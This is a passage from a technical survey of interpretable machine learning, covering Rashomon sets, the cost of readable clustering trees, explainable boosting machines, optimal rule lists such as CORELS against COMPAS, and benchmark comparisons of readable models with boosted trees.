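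One classifier can illustrate all three. Suppose it labels points on a plane as positive if they lie inside a circle. A tree that tests only a point's height cannot distinguish the centre of the circle from a point far to its left. A tree that can make straight cuts in any direction can approximate the circle with a polygon, but the closer the data lie to the circle's edge, the more sides the polygon needs, so no single depth works for all data. If there is a gap around the circle where no data fall, a polygon whose edges stay within the gap makes no mistakes.

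So trees have an advantage where the categories are well separated. But the theorem only establishes that a fixed depth exists, and a tree of that depth may be far too deep for a person to read. Slanted cuts that combine several features are also harder to follow than questions about a single feature. Bressan and colleagues also leave open how to find the tree.

### Many good models

Whether readability costs accuracy on a given task depends on whether some readable model is among the nearly best ones. Breiman pointed out that there are often many nearly best models. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set makes the idea precise. For a class of models F and a small margin θ,

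Rashomon set = all models in F with error ≤ (lowest error in F) + θ

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of F

If the best model is wrong on 20% of the training cases and θ is 0.01, every model that is wrong on at most 21% belongs to the set. If 1,000 of 100,000 models qualify, the ratio is 1%.

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. The easiest version of the argument assumes that the simple models are drawn at random from F. If the Rashomon set contains 1% of F, each simple model has a 99% chance of falling outside it, and the chance that 526 of them all do is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If the set contains 5% of F, the chance is about the same with 104 simple models.

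The three researchers acknowledge that readable models are not a random draw from F. All the small trees might be clustered in one part of F, far from the good models. A second theorem therefore drops the assumption of randomness and requires two conditions instead. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and the measure of error must be smooth, so that models with similar predictions have similar errors. If both hold, the number of good simple models is at least the number of separate balls of a certain size that fit inside the Rashomon set.

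The condition about closeness matters most. Additive models fail it in the worked example because none of them comes close to a function with a strong interaction. Trees can approximate a very wide range of functions, but they may need too many leaves to be readable. Semenova and her co-authors list a standard result for functions constant within each cell of a fixed grid. With d features and N cells, the error bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it with ten features takes 1,024 times as many cells.

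Their experiments are more encouraging than this worst case. They fitted trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree for numerical outcomes, to 52 public data sets. On all 52, the best model's training error fell and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio shrank as the class kept growing. Beyond that point, extra complexity added many bad models and hardly improved the best one. They also suggest a quick check of whether several standard methods score about the same on a task. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to be worth the effort.

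### How noise can help readable models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why Rashomon ratios are often large for data about people. Outcomes such as reoffending are partly random. For example, whether someone commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job, which the data don't record.

The argument starts with noise in the labels, which makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. For example, a model that is wrong on 10% of cases has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per case. If one label in five flips at random, the model appears wrong on 26% of cases and the variance rises to 0.19. Higher variance widens the gap between training and test performance, and an analyst who notices the gap switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. Good models make up a larger fraction of the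 simpler class, so an even simpler one may be among them. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, adds that this happens even when a complex process generated the data, since the analyst still has to avoid fitting the noise.

Semenova and colleagues proved parts of this argument and tested others. As they added noise to several real data sets, the tree depth that predicted best on held-out cases fell. They also flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 data sets and counted every sparse tree of depth four in the Rashomon set. On average, the count rose with the noise. Data sets that were noisy to begin with, such as COMPAS, had more good trees than clean ones such as Car Evaluation. They concede that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

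Label noise should increase the number of models that fall within a fixed margin of the best one. If each label flips with probability ρ, a model with error e appears to have an error of ρ + e(1 − 2ρ), so the gap between any two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ. With one label in five flipped, a gap of five percentage points becomes three, and a simple model that was outside a four-point margin is now inside it. How reassuring this is depends on the source of the noise. If the outcome is truly unpredictable, neither model can do better. If the noise comes from clerical errors, the simple model still gets five more cases in every hundred wrong than the best model, even though the measured gap is only three.

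Simplifying a model also doesn't necessarily make it readable. Semenova and colleagues found that the best number of boosted trees fell as noise increased, but a sum of many trees can stay unreadable after it loses some of them. A high Rashomon ratio among small trees also doesn't show that any of them matches a black box's accuracy, because the ratio compares models with the best one in their own class.

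### Limits of the argument

The argument from noise does not cover computer vision, where Rudin had already accepted that deep learning brought major gains. In her 2025 essay on Breiman, Rudin separates noisy problems, in which the same features can lead to different outcomes, from non-noisy ones, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a chair. She counts computer vision and language as non-noisy. Complex neural networks dominate both fields, and she says the Rashomon effect may not exist there to the same extent.

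For noisy problems, she argues that the same networks have made little difference because they can't make much. Her own experience supports this. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using dispatchers' trouble tickets and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods such as boosting did no better than logistic regression. But her theoretical claim assumes that simple models can represent the complex ones well enough. This assumption matters in the worked example, where the additive model still has about 13 times as much avoidable error as the model with the pair term when the noise variance is 2 and there are 400 training cases.

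Dziugaite and colleagues give another reason why clean data favour complex models. The usual upper bound on estimation error is proportional to √(C/n), where C is the flexibility of the class and n is the number of training cases. If some model in the class is almost perfect, the bound can be proportional to C/n instead. Ignoring constants, when C/n is 0.01, this lowers the bound from 0.1 to 0.01. When the full class contains a nearly perfect model and the readable class does not, only the full class gets the C/n bound. This can outweigh the readable class's advantage of being smaller.

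Developers usually cannot check in advance whether a good readable model exists. The theorems about future performance depend on which models do well on all possible cases, but developers have only a sample. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that even for the training data, the Rashomon set (all the models that perform close to the best) is generally intractable to compute for a neural network. Its experiments instead train the same network repeatedly and count how many of the resulting models come close to the best. For small decision trees, however, algorithms can now list every good model.

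Even when a good readable model exists, finding it can be hard. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a case in which readability requires more computing time but does not reduce accuracy. Rules with three alternatives, such as "(fever and cough) or rash or (headache and stiff neck)", are easy to read. But no efficient algorithm can reliably learn an accurate rule in this form, even when a perfect one exists, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

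The difficulty goes away if the developer accepts a longer form. Any such rule can be rewritten as a list of three-way "or" conditions that must all hold, beginning "(fever or rash or headache) and (fever or rash or stiff neck)". An algorithm can write down every possible triple and remove those that are false for some positive case. With 20 yes-or-no features and their opposites, it starts from 40³ = 64,000 triples. The resulting model can predict just as well, but it may contain too many conditions for anyone to read.

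In practice, the extra computing is often manageable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree, produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method but took up to 100 times as long.

### The price of explainability in clustering

Researchers have proved how much worse a clustering can get when it must be readable. A clustering algorithm divides unlabelled cases into k clusters, each with a centre. In k-means, the error is the sum of the squared distances from each case to its cluster's centre. In k-medians, it is the sum of the unsquared distances, with each distance calculated by adding up the absolute differences in each feature. The boundaries between the clusters with the lowest error can depend on all the features at once, which makes them hard to describe.

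*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020), by Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues, proposed using a threshold tree to define the clusters. Each split in the tree compares one feature with a number, such as "is age below 40?", and each of the k leaves is a cluster. The "price of explainability" is the largest possible ratio, across all data sets, between the clustering error of the best threshold tree and that of the best unrestricted clustering. Dasgupta and colleagues showed that this ratio is at most proportional to k for k-medians and to k² for k-means, and grows at least as fast as the logarithm of k for both.

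Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, nearly settled the question for k-medians. They analysed a simple algorithm that starts from an ordinary clustering and makes random cuts, choosing uniformly among those that separate at least two centres, until each centre has its own leaf. On average, this multiplies the cost by at most

1 + H(k−1), where H(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k−1)

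This comes to about 3.1 for 5 clusters, 3.8 for 10 and 6.2 for 100.

The formula comes from an arrangement in which a case lies at distance 1 from its own centre and at a very large distance D from the k − 1 others, with each centre lying along a different feature. When j of the distant centres remain, the next cut has a probability of about 1/(jD) of separating the case from its own centre, which leaves it assigned to a centre at distance D. The expected extra distance at this stage is therefore D × 1/(jD) = 1/j. Adding up the stages from j = k − 1 down to 1 gives H(k−1), and the original distance supplies the remaining 1. Gupta and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse.

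They also constructed data sets on which every threshold tree has a clustering cost at least about ln k times the optimum, so for large k no tree-building algorithm can guarantee a much smaller factor. In these data sets, one centre is surrounded by cases that are each a single step away along a different feature. Every cut that separates another centre from this one also separates at least one of these cases from it, and the other centres are placed so that many such cuts are needed.

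| | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Price is at most | 1 + H(k−1) | a constant × k ln ln k |
| Price can be at least | about ln k for large k | a constant × k |

Readable models lose much more accuracy with k-means because squaring the distances penalises stray cases more heavily. On some data sets, any single threshold cut already multiplies the sum of squared distances by an amount proportional to k. As of March 2026, the upper and lower bounds for k-means did not yet match. The loss is smaller when the data have few features. With only two, a readable model need multiply the sum by at most a power of the logarithm of k.

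These are worst cases, and Gupta and colleagues remark that practical data often allow good threshold trees. But they also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tree whose cost is within a factor of about ½ ln k of the best tree's cost. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent's proof that an algorithm without random choices can achieve the 1 + H(k−1) bound for k-medians when either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed.

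Relaxing the restriction can reduce the loss of accuracy, as with the pair term in the worked example. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024) cites work showing that trees with more than k leaves, where several leaves can describe one cluster, have better worst-case bounds. It also cites a proof that the trees cannot, in general, be made shallower. Slanted cuts, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly and so remove the loss. But *SpEx* (2025), a study of another tree-based method, notes that the result is arguably less explainable, since a reader has to make sense of a weighted sum at every cut.

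## How do readable models for tabular data work?

Most readable models for tabular data follow one of two designs. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values. A decision tree or rule list sorts cases into groups with yes-or-no conditions and makes the same prediction for every case in a group. Additive models are fairly easy to fit but can become too long to understand as a whole. Small trees and lists are easy to read, but finding the best one is a hard search problem.

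### Additive models

The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced the generalised additive model (GAM) in the 1980s. With d features, it has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve for one feature. The link function g puts the prediction on a scale where adding the terms makes sense. It leaves a price unchanged. For a probability p, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, so the sum never implies a probability below 0 or above 1. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

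A GA2M also has terms for selected pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each pair term is a surface, which software usually draws as a heat map. A pair term can capture an interaction that a plain GAM would miss, and a model that misses interactions is less accurate.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used GA2M. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released it as part of a free software package from Microsoft. If the task is to predict house prices, training goes like this:

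1. The program divides each numerical feature into bins. The age of a house might have up to 256 of them.
2. It starts by predicting the average price for every house and calculates the errors. It then fits a tiny decision tree that may ask only about the house's age. Suppose newer houses sell for $10,000 more than predicted on average, and older ones for $10,000 less. With a learning rate of 0.01, the program corrects its predictions by only 1% of that, or $100 in each direction.
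3. The next tree may ask only about floor area, and it works on the errors that remain. The program goes through all the features in this way and then returns to the first one. For the best accuracy, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds.
4. All the trees about age depend on nothing but age, so their sum is a single stepped curve. The program stores it as a lookup table with one value per bin and no longer needs the trees.
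5. The program then estimates how much each possible pair of features would reduce the remaining error. It ranks the pairs, adds the best ones and fits their surfaces with more small trees.

The program repeats the training on different subsamples of the data and averages the curves. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) explain in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* that this makes the result more stable.

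The tiny steps matter when features overlap. Floor area and number of rooms, for example, largely measure the same thing. If the program took one big step on floor area first, that feature would get nearly all the credit. Taking thousands of tiny steps, rotating through the features, lets the two share the credit, and their order makes no difference.

To make a prediction, the program looks up one value per term and adds them. Suppose a lender's EBM estimates the risk that a borrower will default:

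| Term | This borrower | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.20 |
| Age | 24 | +0.35 |
| Income | $40,000 | −0.20 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +0.90 |
| Loan size | $30,000 | +0.10 |
| Income and loan size together | $40,000 and $30,000 | +0.15 |
| Total | | −0.90 |

Log-odds of −0.90 correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.90), or about 29%. If the curve for missed payments is −0.20 at zero, the same borrower with no missed payments would have total log-odds of −2.00 and a risk of about 12%. The table is the model's whole calculation, so nobody has to approximate it afterwards.

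### What additive models cannot express

A GA2M cannot represent an effect that depends on three features together. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial data in which one feature's effect follows one of four curves, depending on the signs of two other features. A GAM reached an R-squared of 0.476, an EBM with pair terms reached 0.711, and the paper's own method, CALM, reached 0.990. CALM keeps one plot per feature but allows several curves on it, each for a different condition. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off.

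The same paper argues that pair terms make a model harder to read than its formula suggests. In a GA2M of the bicycle data, the hour appeared in one curve and seven surfaces. Moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowered the prediction by about 257 to 430 rentals, depending on the other features. In the CALM version, the drop was always 353. When 25 people answered questions about the effect of the hour, they got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with the GA2M's heat maps. Everyone saw the two models in the same order, so practice may explain part of the difference, and even 54% is not a high score. CALM was also less accurate than an EBM with pair terms on 8 of 14 regression data sets.

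Pair terms can also be misleading. In *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, Charran (2023) warns that EBMs may include spurious interactions with redundant features, and that a single feature may dominate all the pairs.

### Simpler surfaces for pairs

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objected to the shape of the surfaces. An EBM can fit any pattern of steps, and the resulting surface often has irregular contours and sharp local bumps. An engineer who knows the subject can look at such a surface and still be unable to tell whether it makes sense. Koike argues that such a model is transparent in name only, because nobody can check it against what experts know.

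His remedy, the bivariate additive model (BAM), restricts every pair term to one smooth hill or valley:

f = a × exp(−½(u²/s₁² + v²/s₂²))

Here a is the height (negative for a valley), u and v are distances from the centre along the hill's two axes, and s₁ and s₂ are its widths. The hill can be rotated, and each width can differ on the two sides of the centre, so eight numbers describe the surface. The program learns which two features each hill uses by starting with a weighted mixture of all the features and gradually forcing the weights onto one feature per axis.

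Koike's example predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, using three terms. A hill raises the odds for women in first class, a valley lowers them for adults in third class, and a smaller hill raises them for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger the sum was

−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92

which is a survival probability of about 13%. Almost all of it comes from the valley for age and class. The passenger did not survive.

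Koike compared a BAM with 15 terms to an EBM with pair terms on six data sets. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better, for the first three data sets and the AUC for the other three.

| Data set | Measure | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | RMSE | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle rentals | RMSE | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| White wine quality | RMSE | 0.721 | 0.667 |
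| *Titanic* survival | AUC | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Adult income | AUC | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.824 | 0.831 |

The EBM was better on five of the six data sets, and BAM's lead on the *Titanic* data is much smaller than the variation between test sets. On the bicycle data, BAM's error was a third higher than the EBM's, but far lower than the 99.8 of an EBM without pair terms. Koike left the EBM at a setting that allows five pairs per feature, so with 13 features the bicycle model could have up to 65 surfaces as well as 13 curves, while BAM had 15 hills. Some of the EBM's advantage may therefore come from having more terms, and BAM's accuracy generally improved as Koike added hills.

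Representing two separate peaks, such as the morning and evening rush hours, takes several hills, and the reader has to add them up where they overlap. The hills also smooth away real jumps, such as a change at retirement age. Koike did not test whether people find the hills easier to check, so his argument for them is based on comparing plots. The result also depends on the random starting point, so he trained each model ten times and kept the one with the lowest training error.

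### Choosing pairs with a foundation model

Before fitting any surface, the program must choose the right pairs of features. The usual EBM method, FAST, considers only pairs and adds them greedily. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a black-box model to choose the interactions.

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network already trained on many tables. TabPFN, the main one used in the study, learned from synthetic tables. Given a new table, it predicts the missing labels without further training.

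The TabDistill method hides combinations of features from TabPFN and records how its prediction for a case changes. Suppose hiding income changes a prediction by 3 points and hiding loan size changes it by 2. If hiding both changes it by 9 instead of 5, the two features interact. Trying every combination would take too long, so TabDistill uses a more efficient calculation based on the same idea. It lists the strongest interactions for each case, counts which ones come up most often and passes those to an EBM. The EBM then learns its terms from the data in the usual way. TabPFN influences which terms the EBM contains, but a reader can still see every number that goes into a prediction.

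Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 data sets, each with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of which were versions of their own method. When the EBM was limited to one interaction, TabDistill's average rank on regression tasks was 1.82 and FAST's was 3.56 (by mean absolute error, with 1 as the best rank). With eight interactions the ranks were 4.23 and 4.91, since the choice matters less when the model can include more terms. On classification tasks the AUC results were less consistent, and FAST ranked slightly better when the EBM had five or six interactions. The ranks also don't measure how much the error fell, which could be very little.

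TabDistill can detect interactions among three features, which FAST cannot. In data on used Fiat 500 cars, it found that price depended jointly on longitude, latitude and the car's model type. A GA2M cannot include this three-way interaction, which is also harder to plot than a pairwise one because a reader needs a separate map for each model type. Jia and colleagues caution that the method passes on any mistakes in the foundation model and often requires a lot of computation on large data sets.

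### Rule lists and proofs that they are optimal

A rule list handles interactions without special terms, because a rule can combine conditions. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used their CORELS algorithm to predict whether people in Broward County, Florida, would face a new charge within two years. One of the lists it found was:

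- If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS built its rule lists from about 122 candidate conditions, each combining at most two facts. It uses Rudin's formula, searching for the list with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty of λ for each rule. In the main experiments λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people.

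There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose and order up to ten of the conditions, and Angelino and colleagues estimated that a laptop would need 21 million years to try them all. CORELS avoids this with a method called branch and bound, which builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that any list starting with the same rules could reach.

Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of the cases, so its total is 0.335 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.350. Another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 34.5% of all cases. The first matching rule decides each case, so later rules cannot undo those mistakes. Even if the later rules made no mistakes, the total would be at least 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355. Because this is higher than 0.350, CORELS can discard every list that starts with those two rules without evaluating those lists.

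Other bounds make the search faster. If 100 people have identical features and 60 of them were charged again, every possible list gets at least 40 of them wrong, and CORELS can count those errors in advance. Without this bound, CORELS ran out of memory on the Broward County data after more than two hours. When it used the bound, it usually found the best list within a second or two and spent the rest of about a minute proving that nothing better existed. In one run it examined 28 million openings.

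CORELS stops searching when it has examined or ruled out every list that can be built from the conditions it was given, so the list it returns is provably the best of them. The researchers chose the age bands themselves, and a better list might exist with different bands.

### CORELS against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with COMPAS, the secret commercial tool. Over ten rounds of training and testing, lists almost identical to the one above were right about 66.5% of the time and COMPAS about 66.0%. The difference is well within the variation between test sets. Both scores are only about 12 percentage points better than always predicting "no", which would be right 54% of the time because 46% of the people were charged again.

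COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 5 or more as a "yes". This ignores finer distinctions that might still help rank people by risk. COMPAS is also weak evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy because, as Rudin points out, experts designed it by hand and its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. The better evidence is that random forests and other standard methods were not significantly more accurate than CORELS on the same data.

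The short list needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so it leaves fewer chances for typing errors than COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of the COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error.

The list also makes a dispute about racial bias easier to follow. Both models wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black people than for white people. The list does not use race, and CORELS left race out even when it was available. The researchers suggest that the gap may arise because the black people in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes against 2.6 for white people. That does not make the list fair, but because the list is readable, people can argue about whether age and past offences should count.

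### Optimal decision trees

Any rule list can be rewritten as a decision tree, and the same kind of search works for trees, although there are many more trees than rule lists. CART and similar algorithms avoid the search by choosing whichever question helps most at each step. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of its two valves is open. Asking about either valve alone may not help at all, so CART can pass over both questions even though together they predict every failure. Lin, Zhong and colleagues add in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) that such algorithms give no measure of how far the resulting tree is from the best one.

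The GOSDT algorithm minimises the error plus λ for every leaf. It works with unfinished trees, in which some leaves are final and others may still be split. To get a lower bound, it counts the mistakes in the final leaves and assumes the best case for the rest. GOSDT also avoids repeating work when different questions lead to the same group of cases. "Under 25, then male" and "male, then under 25" pick out the same people, so it solves the rest of that branch only once. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) had proved another bound, that every question in an optimal tree must apply to at least 2λ of the cases. With λ at 0.01, the search can ignore any question that applies to fewer than 2% of them.

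Numerical features make the search much larger. A column with 1,000 different incomes has 999 possible places to split. Some earlier programs skipped any split between neighbouring cases with the same label. Lin and colleagues constructed a data set where this shortcut reduced the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

An optimal tree can be much smaller than a greedy one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) compares two trees for the same standard test problem, a greedy one from CART with 16 leaves and an optimal one from GOSDT with nine. It reports that the best methods of the time could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features within about ten minutes. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT by first training a boosted-tree black box and using it to guess where the good trees are. If a guess is wrong, the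 search may miss the best tree.

Trees and rule lists are poor at representing many small effects that add up. If eight yes-or-no features each raise a risk by a different amount, the risk can have 256 levels. An additive model can describe them with eight numbers and a constant, while a tree needs 256 leaves. The predictions of trees and rule lists also jump at each boundary. In the CORELS list, the prediction for a man can change from "yes" to "no" on his 21st birthday.

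### Point scores and formulas

A scoring system is an additive model with whole-number points, so people can use it without a computer. Rudin traces the idea back to a 1928 model of parole violations and gives a modern example, learned from data by the RiskSLIM algorithm, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for a past arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24, and loses a point for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds. Developers often get such points by rounding the weights of a logistic regression, but Rudin warns that this tends to give inaccurate models (a weight of 0.4 rounds to zero). RiskSLIM searches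 for whole-number points directly, which is a much harder problem. Scoring systems cannot represent interactions unless someone adds a combined feature, and they allow few cut-offs. Angelino and colleagues tested a three-item score for deciding which people stopped by New York police to search for weapons. No cut-off was available between one point, which meant searching more than 30% of those stopped, and two points, which found less than a quarter of the weapons.

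Symbolic regression looks for a formula without fixing its form in advance. A program such as PySR starts with many short expressions, changes and recombines them, and keeps those that fit the data well for their length. It can find a formula such as weight/height², which describes an interaction more briefly than any heat map. The search does not prove that its answer is the best, and it takes so much computation that *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* included only one such program. That study also left out artificial data sets, many of which came from exact physical equations and could have favoured methods that adapt closely to such formulas. Short formulas are poor at representing arbitrary thresholds, such as a fee that changes at certain ages, and a formula long enough to include them all may be no easier to read than a black box.

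## How much accuracy do readable models lose on tabular data?

Most of the tests in the previous section came from people introducing a new method. Results differ across larger comparisons of readable models with black boxes. In two of them, additive models such as the explainable boosting machine (EBM) performed well against black boxes. In a third, TabArena, EBMs rank well below boosted trees (black boxes such as XGBoost), and a newer kind of black box has since overtaken both. The size of the loss is less disputed than the ranking. Compared with boosted trees, an EBM typically loses less than 0.01 AUC on classification tasks and noticeably more on regression tasks, where the model predicts a number.

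### Two comparisons that favour readable models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They searched extensively for good settings and scored the models by cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used in turn for testing and the rest for training. This took 68,500 model runs. They also inspected the additive models' plots to judge how readable each one is in practice.

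This conclusion rules out only a strict trade-off, in which a readable model always does worse. Readable models could still lose a little accuracy on average. The study also concentrated on additive models and, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* points out, did not consider some other readable approaches.

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, measured the differences on 40 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Of these, 24 used real data on subjects such as credit, marketing and health, and 16 were artificial tasks built around interactions. He compared two black boxes, the widely used boosted-tree programs XGBoost and LightGBM, with the EBM and three much smaller readable models. One of the three, RuleFit, takes if-then rules from a collection of trees and keeps a weighted selection of them. The other two are versions of his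 own method, IAIML, which adds up weighted patterns of at most two conditions each, along with some of the original features. One version, IAIML-A, can also use simple combinations of two features, such as their product. He chose the settings for all six models without using the test cases.

He compared complexity by counting the fitted pieces a reviewer would have to check. A piece is a leaf in boosted trees, a lookup-table cell in an EBM, and a rule, pattern or other weighted term in the small models.

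| Model | AUC, 24 real data sets | AUC, all 40 | Pieces to check, all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9080 | 0.9188 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 0.9174 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 0.9168 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 0.9118 | 131 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 0.9105 | 122 |
| IAIML-A | 0.8980 | 0.9048 | 120 |

On the real data, LightGBM's AUC is 0.0014 higher than the EBM's, which means it would correctly order about 14 more of every 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. The EBM ranks first overall only because it did better on the artificial tasks. Krishnamoorthy had no obvious reason to favor the EBM, since it beat his own method.

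The two versions of IAIML trail the EBM and the boosted trees by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points on all 40 tasks. In tests of IAIML-A against each of the other five models, only the EBM's lead was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

By his count, an EBM has nearly as many pieces as LightGBM, but he acknowledges that the pieces are not equally hard to read. Dozens of an EBM's cells may form a single curve that a person can read at a glance, while a leaf in LightGBM makes only a small correction to the predictions of thousands of others. A RuleFit rule tends to contain three or four conditions, so RuleFit's 131 pieces take longer to read than 122 short patterns.

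Krishnamoorthy's experiments also show that small models can do badly because many of them first discard any feature that predicts little by itself. With this screening, his method had an average AUC of 0.848. When it also kept features that are informative only in combination with another, the average rose to 0.907. The artificial tasks exaggerate this improvement because he designed many of them to contain such pairs. In one task, with two interacting pairs hidden among 100 features, IAIML-A scored 0.960, the EBM 0.956 and LightGBM 0.870. When the answer depended on groups of three features at once, all six models did little better than guessing.

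### TabArena and the Elo rating

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) argue in *TabArena* that many standard test collections are outdated or flawed. They reviewed 1,053 data sets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. They removed duplicates, data generated by a formula, images converted into tables, and data sets with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training cases. Nine of the 72 data sets in one earlier collection met their criteria.

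Their first study covered 16 models, including the EBM. For nearly every model, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. They reported up to three versions of each model: the default, the best single setting (tuned), and a weighted average of several settings (tuned and ensembled). Several of the researchers develop competing black-box models, but the range of settings they searched for the EBM came from its developers.

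TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Each pair of models plays one game per data set, and the model with the lower error wins. If two models have ratings A and B, the expected chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. The researchers set a random forest with default settings at 1000.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the full 99-entry leaderboard as of October 2026. The next table compares the tuned and ensembled versions of the EBM and LightGBM.

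| Data sets | EBM, Elo | LightGBM, Elo | Chance that LightGBM wins | EBM's extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 1254 | 1410 | 71% | about 4% |
| 38 classification | 1302 | 1416 | 66% | about 3.5% |
| 13 regression | 1150 | 1515 | 89% | about 7% |

Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so the last column has to come from another measure. TabArena also reports improvability, the percentage of a model's error that the best model on the same data set avoids:

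improvability = (model's error − lowest error) / model's error

This averages 20.6% for the EBM and 17.1% for LightGBM. If the lowest error is 1, the EBM's error is 1/(1 − 0.206) = 1.26 and LightGBM's is 1/(1 − 0.171) = 1.21, so the EBM's error is about 4% higher. The conversion is rough because it starts from averages over different data sets.

For yes-or-no tasks, TabArena defines the error as 1 − AUC. If LightGBM has an AUC of 0.900, an EBM with 3.5% more error has an AUC of about 0.897. For regression, the error is the RMSE. Since R-squared depends on squared errors, 7% more RMSE means about 14% more unexplained variance, and an R-squared of 0.80 would fall to about 0.77. The regression figures are less certain because they come from only 13 data sets. The error bar for the EBM's regression rating extends 190 points below the estimate.

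Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction, but on the leaderboard a tuned and ensembled random forest now has an Elo of 1173, about 80 points below the EBM, although it is slightly ahead on the regression tasks. Linear models, one of the two readable options he had in mind, score 988 overall and only 435 on regression. On regression, the EBM's lead over a linear model is about twice LightGBM's lead over the EBM, so the choice of readable model can matter more than the choice between a readable model and a black box.

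### The cost has grown since 2025

The performance cost of a readable model is measured against the best model of any kind, not just against boosted trees. In 2026, the best model for small and medium-sized tables is usually a tabular foundation model, the kind of pretrained network that TabDistill uses to choose interactions. *FTFM* (Grabocka, 2026) describes how such a network processes the labelled training cases and the new cases together in a single pass.

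Foundation models are opaque in an unusual way. Training boosted trees on loan data produces trees specific to loans, which an analyst could at least print out. A foundation model uses the same parameters for loans as for house prices, and its prediction for one applicant can depend on every row of the training table. TabFM, one of the largest, has 1.64 billion parameters.

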